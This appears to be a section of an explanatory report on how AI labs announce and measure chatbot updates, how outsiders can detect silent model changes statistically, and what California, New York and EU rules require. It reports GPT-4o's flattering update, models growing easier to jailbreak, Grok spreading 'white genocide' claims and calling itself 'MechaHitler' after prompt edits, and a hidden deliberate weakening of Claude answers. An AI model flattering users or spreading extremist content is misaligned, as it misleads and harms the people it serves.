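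OpenAI could truthfully describe the new Luna as more accurate than the August model or less accurate than the 7 October version. Someone who last used ChatGPT in the summer would care about the August comparison, but a daily user would care about the October one, having used that version for three weeks. OpenAI faced a similar choice in August with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to 9to5Mac, OpenAI compared the model's errors with those of GPT-5.5 Instant. That was the right comparison for people whose default model was changing.

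An announced improvement can also depend on which run of a test the lab reports. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement of GPT-6 Astra. The earliest gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About three hours later, the rates were 2% and 9.4%, and four other metrics had changed too. Astra's rate was 66% lower than Sol's in the first version and 79% lower in the second. By the time Fortune published its report, the hallucination rates were back to the original figures. OpenAI keeps a change log for Astra's system card, but Fortune had to work out the changes to the announcement from the Internet Archive.

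OpenAI tested the September versions of GPT-6 Sol and Luna on real conversations in which users had flagged errors. Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026) reports that Sol made about half as many mistakes as its predecessor. Suppose an older and a newer model are equally accurate overall but fail on different questions. If testers take a thousand conversations in which the older model went wrong, it might fail again on 700 of them, while the newer model fails on only 350. The newer model would make half as many mistakes on the test without being any better in general use. How much this affects Sol's result depends on which models' errors the users had flagged.

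OpenAI also said that the September models' answers in technical and coding conversations were slightly shorter but kept their substance. That claim would be worth testing, and a lab could do it by counting how many of the useful points in the old answers also appear in the new ones. OpenAI made no such claim in the October note on Luna.

Live traffic consists of questions people really ask, so it avoids the problem of unusual prompts. TechBriefly (2026) reports that health answers flagged by OpenAI's monitoring for possible factual problems fell by 71% over two months. But users may have asked easier questions in the second month, or OpenAI may have changed the monitor, so the fall alone does not show that the model improved.

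A percentage fall also doesn't show the starting rate. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on its October 2025 update to GPT-5 and reported that responses that failed to meet its standard fell by 65% to 80%. If 10 in 1,000 responses had failed before the update, 2 to 3.5 still did afterwards, and if 300 had failed, 60 to 105 still did. Both would be large improvements, but a user in distress would have good reason to treat the two models differently.

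### Warmer, but not more flattering

OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer in August 2025, after users complained that it felt too formal. In its announcement on X, the company called the changes subtle and said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy compared with the previous personality. It gave "Good question" and "Great start" as examples of the new manner and distinguished them from flattery.

Whether "Great start" is encouragement or flattery depends on whether the person has made a great start. A grader who treats the phrase as ordinary politeness will find no rise in flattery, while one who checks whether the praise was deserved may find a large rise. OpenAI did not publish its definition of flattery with the announcement, so users could not tell which kind it had measured.

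It gave no sample size either, so users could not tell how large a rise the tests might have missed.

A year later, OpenAI announced the opposite kind of change without showing results for it. In the Japanese version of its August 2026 announcement, *ChatGPT の GPT‑5.6 Sol を改善し、無料ユーザーの利用機会を拡大* (2026), OpenAI promised that GPT-5.6 Sol would offer useful corrections when agreeing would not help. This is a claim about sycophancy, but the system card for the release has no sycophancy results.

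Anthropic's claim that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor has better support, because the company also measured the opposite fault and reported the result. Google changed how often Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used tables between the preview and the stable version, and Kempf and colleagues found no documentation of the change. Without an announcement, there is no claim to check, but a developer whose software expected a table would still have had to work out why the output had changed.

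OpenAI released its chat version of GPT-6.2 later in November 2026. Mynavi News described it as better at understanding images, searching the web and following complicated instructions. OpenAI had already published a system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. According to thezvi, who quotes the card, both models had become easier to jailbreak during development, and OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse.

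Those results are relevant to users of the chat version only if OpenAI tested that version, or if tuning for chat did not change the model's refusals. In August, OpenAI avoided this problem by publishing a separate card for the chat version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Safety results also cannot support claims about images and web searches. To judge those claims, a reader would need a comparison between the chat version and the model it replaced, on the kinds of images and searches that people bring to ChatGPT.

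### Reasons for releasing without certainty

Labs have sound reasons not to wait for certainty. Keeping the old version in use does harm, because it has faults too. Suppose the old version makes factual errors in 10% of its answers, the new version makes them in 8%, and the chatbot gives 100 million answers a day. If the lab delays the new version by 30 days for more testing, users receive 60 million more answers with errors. Every update also breaks some answers, so a lab that refused to accept any regression could never release one.

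This argument supports a claim that the new version is better on average, if the lab tested it on prompts like those its users send. It does not show that the change is good for everyone, or that the new errors are no worse than the old. If the new version also gave dangerous advice once in a million answers, that would happen 100 times a day. Someone has to decide whether 2 million fewer ordinary mistakes a day justify that harm, because the average error rate does not account for how serious each mistake is.

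Average error rates rose with the Luna update, so OpenAI would have to argue that users gain more from brevity and candour than they lose from the extra errors. That may be true, since people often skip long answers and an assistant that flatters less may give more useful advice on decisions. But readers can't weigh the gains against the losses without knowing how much the error rates rose, and OpenAI left those figures out of its text.

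Labs also cite user preferences. When OpenAI cut the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking in January 2026, it said users preferred faster responses. Users are the best judges of whether an answer is pleasant to read, so it makes sense to ask them when choosing a default tone, but their preferences are much weaker evidence of accuracy. Someone who asks how to treat a burn usually cannot tell which of two confident answers is wrong, and the flattering GPT-4o update had done well in trials with users.

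TechBriefly also reports that a panel of doctors compared answers from GPT-5.5 Instant with answers by physicians in 3,500 representative health conversations, and rated the model's answers higher for accuracy, communication and completeness. This supports the claim that the model's typical answer is good. It does not show that the model had improved, because the panel compared it with physicians rather than with the previous version. It also does not rule out rare dangerous answers. Even if the panel had found none in all 3,500 conversations, the true rate could still be almost one in 1,000 by the rule of three.

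Labs need another kind of test to support a claim of reliability. In June 2025, OpenAI launched o3-pro, a model designed to think longer than o3, and counted a question as solved only if the model got it right in all four attempts. Suppose two models each answer 75% of questions correctly on average. A model that always gets the same three quarters right scores 75% on this test, while one with a 75% chance on every question scores about 32%. The usual average would not distinguish them, but users would find the first far more dependable.

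When a lab tunes a model that it has already assessed for dangerous uses, it may argue that the predecessor's safeguards still apply. OpenAI rated the updated Luna as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and Infobae reports that the company kept the safeguards it used for the 7 October version. This argument is reasonable for safeguards outside the model, such as software that screens requests, because tuning does not alter them. But the model's own refusals come from training, and further training can weaken them, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.2's resistance to jailbreaks. If the lab has retested the refusals, the argument can support a claim that the new version is not much easier to misuse. It is not evidence about whether the model flatters people or gets medical facts wrong.

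Labs also justify saying little about an update on the grounds that the change is subtle. OpenAI explained in May 2025 that it had not announced the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. If a lab announced every minor adjustment at length, users would stop reading, and important changes would be harder to find. But a lab has to measure a change to learn how subtle it is, and OpenAI's expectation about GPT-4o turned out to be wrong.

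A change that affects a small percentage of answers can still affect a large number of them. OpenAI said in August 2026 that a billion people use ChatGPT every week. If each receives ten answers a week, a fault in one answer out of 200 affects 50 million answers. The fault may also be concentrated among a few kinds of user, who would find it obvious.

### Releasing in stages

The best argument for releasing an update despite uncertainty is that some faults appear only in real use, so more tests before release would not find them. A lab can instead give the new version to a small share of users, monitor the answers and go back to the old version if something is wrong.

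Releasing a new version to a small share of users first works well for faults that a monitor can recognise. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 million answers a day, and the new version doubles the rate of a certain kind of bad answer from 10 to 20 in 100,000. If the lab gives the new version to 1% of users, it collects a million answers in one day and expects 200 bad ones instead of 100, an increase far larger than chance would produce. If it reverts that evening, about 100 extra bad answers have reached people, compared with 10,000 if it had released the new version to everyone at once.

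OpenAI's monitoring led it to quickly withdraw an o4-mini snapshot in June 2025. The company did not say how many people had used the snapshot or how many bad answers they had received.

The method is much weaker for faults that no one is monitoring for. OpenAI, for example, took 25 days to correct the shortened Extended setting of GPT-5.2 Thinking. Harm that builds up slowly, such as emotional reliance, may not appear in a trial of a few days, and a very rare fault may not occur in the first million answers.

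Going back to the old version also doesn't help someone who has already acted on a bad answer. A lab that releases in stages can claim that it is likely to notice certain faults early and limit how many people they reach, but not that the new version is free of them. Users in the first stage may not have been told about the risk they are taking.

### The promise of May 2025

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle changes to the models in ChatGPT and to explain the known limitations of incremental updates, as it did for major launches. The table shows how it described nine later changes in its Model Release Notes. The last description comes from Releasebot's copy of the notes, and the others come from OpenAI's own page.

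| Change | When OpenAI described it | Faults or limits in the entry |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, length of answers (June 2025) | When it withdrew the snapshot | Rise in content flags |
| Advanced Voice, more natural speech (June 2025) | At release | Occasional drops in audio quality, and unintended sounds |
| GPT-5 Instant, responses to distress (October 2025) | At release | None |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, thinking time (10 January 2026) | In an entry of 4 February | The mistaken cut to the Extended setting |
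| GPT-5.2 Instant, more conversational (January 2026) | At release | None |
| GPT-5.2 Instant, more measured tone (February 2026) | At release | None |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, fewer teasing phrases (March 2026) | At release | None |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, easier to read (May 2026) | At release | Loss of the canvas, a writing and coding tool |
| GPT-6 Luna, shorter and less flattering (October 2026) | At release | None |

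OpenAI has mostly kept the first half of the promise, though nobody outside the company can count the changes it never announced. It announced several changes that many users would hardly have noticed, such as the March update that cut phrases like "You'll never believe…". The Model Release Notes have no entry for the warmer GPT-5 or for the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI announced both elsewhere.

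Its record on limitations is poor. Of the nine entries, only the one on Advanced Voice warned users at release about faults in how the new version behaved. In that entry, published about five weeks after the promise, OpenAI wrote that it had observed unexpected variations in tone and pitch during testing, that some voices had the problem more than others, and that users might occasionally hear sounds resembling adverts, gibberish or background music.

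When an entry lists no limitations, OpenAI may not have known of any. For a small change of tone, it may have run few tests and found nothing. OpenAI also reports many regressions in system cards, including the self-harm result for GPT-5.6 Sol. The promise was about what it tells people when it announces an update, and few of those people read system cards, though one could argue that reporting regressions there is enough. With Luna, OpenAI knew on the day of the announcement that the new version made more factual errors, but the free users who got it learnt from the note only that its answers would be shorter and less flattering.

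## How can people outside the lab tell that a model has changed?

A lab can't announce a change it doesn't know about, and several of the changes that annoyed users most in 2025 and 2026 were faults the lab had not noticed. People outside the lab can look for such changes by saving a product's answers to a set of prompts and comparing them with its later answers to the same prompts. A few hundred prompts can be enough to show that something has changed, though usually not what or why.

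### Worse answers without a new model

The table lists nine changes to Anthropic's Claude and to Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. None of them was a new model or a tuned version, and in most cases users complained before the company explained the change.

| Product | What changed | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September 2025, longer on some platforms |
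| Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 | Stray characters and coding errors appeared in answers | 25 August to 2 September 2025 (28 August for Opus) |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3, perhaps Sonnet 4 | Software sometimes dropped the likeliest token | Late August to 4 September 2025 (12 September for Opus) |
| Claude Code | Less thinking by default | 4 March to 7 April 2026 |
| Claude Code | The model lost its earlier reasoning after a break | 26 March to 10 April 2026 |
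| Claude Code | An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April 2026 |
| Grok | An unauthorised instruction on a political topic | A few hours on 14 May 2025 |
| Grok | Old instructions came back into use | 16 hours on 7 and 8 July 2025 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Hidden, deliberate weakening of answers about building language models | A few days from 9 June 2026 |

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains the three faults of that summer. The company runs Claude on three kinds of chip and adjusts its software for each. One fault sent some short Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for very long ones. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message to Anthropic's coding tool go to the wrong kind of server. Their follow-up messages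 tended to go to the same server, so some people had far more trouble than others.

Another fault gave high probabilities to tokens that should rarely appear, so a user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer. The remaining fault was in code that quickly picks out the most probable tokens, and it sometimes dropped the top one. If it dropped "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is", the software would probably choose "Sydney". A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this bug until August, when Anthropic removed the workaround because it thought it had fixed the underlying cause.

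Anthropic had run its usual benchmarks and tried the changes on small groups first. The benchmarks missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still pass the task. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone badly, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. Complaints began in early August, and the company opened an investigation late that month. Its first list of affected models was incomplete. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, reproduces an early September notice that names Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5. Anthropic's running log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), added Opus 3 on 12 September.

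The faults of 2026 affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. In March the company cut Claude Code's default thinking effort from high to medium, because long thinking could make the screen seem frozen. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at the medium setting. It told users about the change in a message inside the tool, and they soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. But most stayed on the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find.

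Three weeks later, Anthropic tried to make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for more than an hour, by clearing the model's old reasoning once when the user came back. A bug made the software clear it again at every later turn. The model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews, several kinds of automated test and everyday use by Anthropic's staff all missed the bug because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments then hid it from engineers trying to reproduce it, who needed more than a week to find the cause.

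The April fault was a line in the system prompt that told the model to limit final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25 words. Anthropic had found no regression in weeks of internal testing. It later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the prompt to see what each one did, and took this line out after one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Fortune (2026) reports that by then several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

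### Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025, somebody edited Grok's prompt without authorisation, and the chatbot began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes one such reply, to a user who had only asked about a baseball player's salary. The replies stopped within a few hours, but xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before explaining what had happened. Neowin reports that the edit bypassed xAI's code review, so any tests that depended on the review would not have run.

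A similar edit in February had briefly made Grok censor sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. An xAI co-founder blamed that edit on a rogue employee. After the May incident, xAI promised round-the-clock monitoring and, VentureBeat reports, began to publish Grok's system prompts so that anyone could check them.

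Less than two months later, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, said an update elsewhere in the code had brought discarded instructions back into use. The company took out some of the instructions to see which mattered, and blamed three passages that Willison (2025) quotes. One told Grok to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging. Publishing a system prompt does not help outsiders much if other code can add instructions to it.

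### A change that users were not meant to notice

People who complained about Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 were mainly reacting to something they had read. In the launch post, Anthropic said that the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 would answer requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities, and that users would be told when this happened. Anthropic described a further safeguard, for requests about building large language models, in the 319-page system card but not in the post. Willison (2026) quotes the original passage, in which Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but less effectively, and that users would see no sign of this. The company listed three possible methods: rewriting the prompt, steering the model's internal calculations, and a small amount of extra training.

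Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) has since changed. It now describes a visible fallback to an Opus model, but still records that the first version modified Claude's capabilities while it was running. The complaint was therefore correct about the policy, but it doesn't show that many people received weaker answers. Anthropic expected the policy to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

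Anthropic apologised within days. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's reasons for hiding the safeguard. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand probing, and that it could release a hidden one sooner and aim it more narrowly, with few false alarms. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false alarms while the company refined the visible version.

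In its report on Claude Code that spring, Anthropic had written that it never intentionally degrades its models. The first Fable safeguard intentionally degraded the model for a narrow set of requests. An outsider would probably not have detected this by testing, because it affected only about three in 10,000 typical requests. It became known because Anthropic disclosed it and somebody read the card closely.

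### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

The best-known attempt to test such complaints is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. OpenAI's API offered snapshots of GPT-4 from March and June 2023, so the researchers could put the same questions to both. In one task, they asked whether numbers such as 17,077 were prime and told the model to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

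Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University replied that every number in the test was prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "yes" and zero by always answering "no". They tried numbers that were not prime and found that GPT-4 had mostly switched from one habitual answer to the other. They interpreted this as a change in behaviour rather than a loss of capability, because neither version was really checking whether the numbers were prime.

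Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers to the test, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on an even mix, so the June version did about as badly as that, while the March version seems to have had some skill at the task after all. The researchers attributed part of the drop to the June version being less likely to follow the instruction to think step by step. Rewording the prompt might have restored the old accuracy, so the drop doesn't show that the ability was lost.

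They also found that the share of GPT-4's answers to programming problems that ran without editing had dropped from 52% to 10%. The June version often put formatting marks around its code, which the test counted as a failure. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the code itself might have been just as good. That is a fair defence of the model, but software that ran the answers directly would still have broken. Users who depend on a model need to know about changes in its behaviour as well as its ability.

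### Comparing 200 saved prompts

Suppose a user has 200 prompts with clear right answers. The model passed 180 of them in the spring (90%) and passes 170 in the autumn (85%). If the two scores came from separate samples of prompts, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.875 × 0.125 × 2/200), or about 3.3 percentage points, where 0.875 is the average of the two scores. The 5-point fall would then be about 1.5 standard errors. A gap at least that large would occur about 13% of the time if nothing had changed, so the result is not significant at the usual 5% level.

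That calculation doesn't use the fact that the prompts were the same both times. Suppose that 14 prompts newly fail and 4 newly pass. The other 182 got the same verdict twice, so they do not show which version is better. If nothing had changed, each of the 18 prompts that switched would have been equally likely to switch in either direction. The chance of a split at least this uneven would then be about 3% (McNemar's test, p ≈ 0.03), so the user can be fairly confident that something has changed.

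The score would fall by the same amount if 30 prompts newly failed and 20 newly passed. But when 50 results change, a split at least that uneven happens by chance about 20% of the time. The user therefore has to keep the result for each prompt, because the two totals alone don't show how many prompts changed in each direction.

Someone who saves 200 prompts because the model answered them well will include some that it passed by luck. If the model's real chance of passing each prompt is 95%, about ten will fail on the next run even if the model hasn't changed. None can newly pass, because all of them passed the first time. The paired test would then give p ≈ 0.002, and the user would confidently but wrongly conclude that the model had declined. To avoid this, the user can rerun all the chosen prompts and use the second run as the baseline.

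Repeated checks cause false alarms too. At the 5% level, a user who runs the test every week should expect two or three a year. If another language model grades the answers, that model may also change between tests, so it is safer to keep the old answers and have the same grader mark both sets on the same day.

Even with pairing, detecting a small decline takes many prompts, and few users have enough with known answers. If the 3% drop that Anthropic found in April meant a fall from 80% to 77%, a user who tested each version on a separate sample of prompts would need about 2,900 per version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A user who ran the same prompts on both versions would need about 960 if 7% of them newly failed and 4% newly passed.

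### Do two endpoints serve the same model?

An outsider does not need right answers to check whether a model has changed. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin treat this as a statistical problem in *Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?* (2024). They focus on open models such as Meta's Llama, which many companies offer through their own endpoints, the addresses where programs send requests. A company may compress the model to save money, or train it further, without telling its customers.

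To run the test, a user sends each of several prompts to the endpoint multiple times, then does the same with a reference, such as a copy of the model run from the published weights. A program compares pairs of answers to the same prompt, for example by counting how often they have the same character in the same position. If both sets of answers come from the same model, two answers from different sets should be about as similar as two from the same set. Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 within one set, 0.62 within the other and 0.55 between them (invented figures). The test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy, whose square here is 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12.

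To see whether 0.12 is large, the program pools the answers to each prompt, splits them into two sets at random and repeats the calculation, perhaps a thousand times. If only two of the thousand random splits give 0.12 or more, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Gao and colleagues' test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of alterations, using an average of ten answers per prompt. In the summer of 2024, they applied it to 31 commercial endpoints serving four Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. At a cent per answer, a test with 25 prompts would cost a user $5, for 250 answers from each of the two sources being compared.

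For commercial models with private weights, users have to use answers they saved earlier as the reference. A positive result then shows that the model's answers have changed since that date, possibly for the better.

### Tracking token probabilities

A user can learn more from each request if the API returns the model's probabilities along with its answer. Suppose the probability of "Canberra" falls from 97% to 96%. A user who only counts answers would need more than 5,000 from before the change and as many from after it to have a good chance of noticing. If the API reports the probabilities, a few requests may be enough.

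In practice, the probabilities vary slightly from one request to the next because servers do the arithmetic in slightly different ways. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), by Timothée Chauvin and colleagues, deals with this by averaging. The user sends a short prompt many times, asks for a single token of output each time, and records the logarithms of the probabilities. Later, the user repeats the requests and tests whether the averages have moved by more than the usual variation. This method could detect a change as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

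Many APIs do not return token probabilities, and chat apps don't show them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2026) describes a test that needs only the model's output. It uses prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At a very low temperature, the model nearly always picks the likelier one, so a tiny change in the weights can visibly change how often each token appears. Chauvin and colleagues easily found such prompts for models that answer without a reasoning stage, and reported that their test cost about one-thirtieth as much as existing output-only methods.

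These methods would have caught some of the changes in the table at the start of this section and missed others. When 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, a sample of 250 answers would have included about two of them, too few to notice. At 16%, it would have included about 40. The bug that dropped the most likely token occurred when the software chose a token, so the reported probabilities might have looked normal while the answers went wrong. A test that sends only one message would have missed the Claude Code bug that began after an hour's break. Tests through the API would have missed all of the Claude Code faults.

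Very sensitive tests also react to harmless changes. When Anthropic repaired the token-selection code, it warned developers that the correct version might include slightly different tokens near its cut-off. A monitor might have flagged both the fault and the repair. The user still has to grade some answers to learn whether a change matters.

Deliberate routing can affect test results too. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Mythos 5 scored 88%. The two have the same weights, but Fable's safeguards routed 20.9% of the attempts to Opus 4.8.

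### Snapshots and retirement dates

The clearest way to tell whether a tuned version is worse is to give the old and new versions the same prompts on the same day. A developer can do this as long as the lab offers both snapshots. OpenAI had planned to retire GPT-4's March 2023 snapshot that September, but after hearing from developers it kept the snapshot available until at least June 2024. Chen and colleagues could balance their test with composite numbers after the criticism only because they still had access to both snapshots, since their saved answers covered only the original questions.

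Once a lab retires a version, people outside the lab can study it only through saved answers. Users who may want to compare GPT-5.6 Sol with its successor in ChatGPT therefore need to collect answers before Sol leaves the menu in December. They should save several answers to each prompt and note the date, the settings and any system prompt. Doing this before the last week is safer because a lab can also suspend access. Anthropic did so with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a time after launch, and users who had saved nothing could not have run a comparison until access returned.

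A snapshot fixes the model's weights, but the lab can still change the software that serves them. The routing fault of August 2025 affected people who called Sonnet 4 through the API, and requesting a dated snapshot would not have protected them. A snapshot can still help a user locate a fault. If a tool's answers have got worse but the same prompts sent directly to the snapshot work as well as before, the problem is probably in the tool. In April 2026, that comparison would have pointed to Claude Code rather than the model.

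### How much is a complaint worth?

Even if a model never changes, some people will have good reason to think it has. Suppose a million people each ask 20 questions a week and 10% of the answers are bad. The average person gets two bad answers, but by chance about 11,000 people will get six or more each week, and many of them will conclude the model has got worse. People who have a good week rarely post about it. Users also bring harder tasks to a model as they come to trust it, and notice faults they overlooked when it was new.

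Users complain all the time, and a lab cannot treat each complaint as evidence that a model has changed. In both 2025 and 2026, Anthropic found it hard to tell early reports from normal variation. Users were right both times that answers had got worse, and they had also been right about GPT-4o's flattery.

A sudden rise in complaints is better evidence of a problem than the fact that some people are complaining. Suppose, using invented rates, that something is wrong in 5% of weeks, and that complaints jump in 60% of those weeks but in only 10% of the others. After a jump, the chance that something is wrong is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.095), or 24%. That is far from proof, but it is nearly five times the original 5% and would justify an afternoon of testing. Complaints about Claude jumped on 29 August 2025, the day Anthropic changed how it spread traffic across its servers, but the company did not connect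 the two at first.

Specific reports help even more, because they give engineers something to reproduce. A complaint that "Claude has become stupid" could have almost any cause, including bad luck. It is more useful to report that Thai characters appeared in an English answer, or that the model lost its earlier reasoning after the user took a lunch break. Anthropic said that the specific examples users sent in or posted allowed it to find and fix the Claude Code problems.

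Users have been less reliable at identifying causes. Anthropic stated in its 2025 report that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders could check part of that claim by running the same prompts at busy and quiet hours and applying the paired test. The following March, however, some users correctly suspected that Anthropic had traded quality for speed. It had cut thinking effort, knowing that answers would be slightly worse.

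## What should a lab disclose so that users can judge a change?

California requires labs to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The reports deal mainly with catastrophic risks, so a lab can obey both laws without telling users that its chatbot has become more flattering or less accurate. A one-page notice could cover such changes.

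### What the law requires when a lab changes a model

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law's text, that total includes any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning the developer adds later. A tuned version of a frontier model is therefore still a frontier model, but it needs a new report only if the developer has substantially modified it.

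SB 53 does not define that phrase. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* shows that a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework explaining how it decides when the phrase applies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with SB 53 and the EU's rules, gives no test for deciding this. A lab could compare each update only with the one before, so ten small updates might add up to a large change without a report.

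The report must state the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and general restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains all this satisfies the law, even if it doesn't compare the model with the previous version.

SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in certain ways, such as through a cyberattack without human oversight. If the law had been in force in April 2025 and had covered the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI could have complied without mentioning flattery. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk and a large developer's compliance with its own framework. Future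 of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

A lab that keeps a tuned version for its own staff does not have to publish a report. Large developers instead send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. These summaries are exempt from public records requests.

The EU's strictest duties start at a lower level, 10²⁵ operations, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Labs can meet these duties by following a Code of Practice. The chairs who led drafting of its safety chapter call the Code a voluntary tool in a statement on a Future of Life Institute website. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the chapter's signatories and says the European Commission was to begin enforcement in August 2026.

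Signatories of the Code's transparency chapter promise to keep their model documentation up to date and to give relevant parts to companies that build the model into their own products (European Commission, 2025). Under the safety chapter, signatories write a Model Report for the EU's AI Office. OpenAI says in its framework that it will update this report if it has reason to believe that the grounds for accepting the model's risks have materially weakened, for example because further post-training has changed what the model can do.

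OpenAI will also consider every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will consider an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable one is due in less than a month. At the pace of releases in late 2026, a new model could often be that close. The framework also mentions lighter tests that OpenAI may run when it releases an updated model, but it includes no commitment to publish the results.

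New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, mirrors California's report requirement, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The act exempts companies that only build products on other firms' models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. A bank that rewrites its chatbot's system prompt would therefore not have to report the change under the act.

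New York's RAISE Act sets up an office that can make rules, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the regulator may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. Such rules might specify when a tuned version needs a report.

| Rules | Does a routine tuned version need a new report? | Who can read it? |
|---|---|---|
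| California's SB 53 | Only if the developer considers the model substantially modified | Anyone |
| EU Code of Practice | Usually not, on OpenAI's reading, unless the risks have materially changed | The AI Office; companies that build on the model get separate documentation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | As in California, unless new rules say otherwise | Anyone |

### What labs disclose by choice

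The system card is based on the model card, which Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2019. They wanted developers to publish a short document with every model, covering its intended uses, its limits, and its test results for different groups of people. One of their examples compared two versions of a program for detecting toxic comments, and showed that the older version had done badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". Most release notes for tuned versions of chatbots don't include a comparison like this.

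Researchers at Stanford and other universities measure what companies disclose in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. They score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators about how it builds its flagship model and what happens after release. One indicator covers the methods a developer uses to acquire training data. For this indicator, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of the December 2025 edition, uses Anthropic's own documents to list the company's methods: crawling the web, using data from its products, licensing, human annotation and generating data with models.

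The average score in that edition was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, though part of the fall may be because the researchers had added new indicators and companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use the models and with what effects. The index does not track each tuned version, so a company with a high score might still tell users very little about its latest update.

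Labs have an argument against detailed rules. In a post on its SB 53 framework, Anthropic welcomed the law because it stops labs from quietly dropping practices they had adopted voluntarily. It also called for a federal law under which labs would update their system cards after substantial modifications, but it wanted the requirements to be "flexible" and "lightweight". The reason, according to Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, is that safety practices are still at an early stage. A law that named particular tests would become outdated. GPT-6 Astra's test suite would have been useless for GPT-4o, and today's tests may be just as unsuitable in two years. But whichever tests are in use, a lab can say which version it released, what got worse and what it left untested.

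### The Model Spec and its changelog

Users can't tell from OpenAI's Model Spec changelog alone whether a model has changed. The changelog records changes in how the company wants its models to behave, and the text can change while the models stay the same. On 27 October 2025, for instance, OpenAI revised the Spec to say more explicitly that a model should respect users' relationships with other people, but described this as spelling out a longstanding goal.

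In April 2025, GPT-4o became much more flattering even though OpenAI's Model Spec continued to discourage flattery. OpenAI later admitted that stating its goals "isn't enough on its own" and that it needed strong evaluations to back them up.

In October 2026, OpenAI revised the Spec on the day it updated GPT-6 Luna. A reader who compared the two editions could see which style guidance OpenAI had removed, but not how often Luna flattered people before and after the update.

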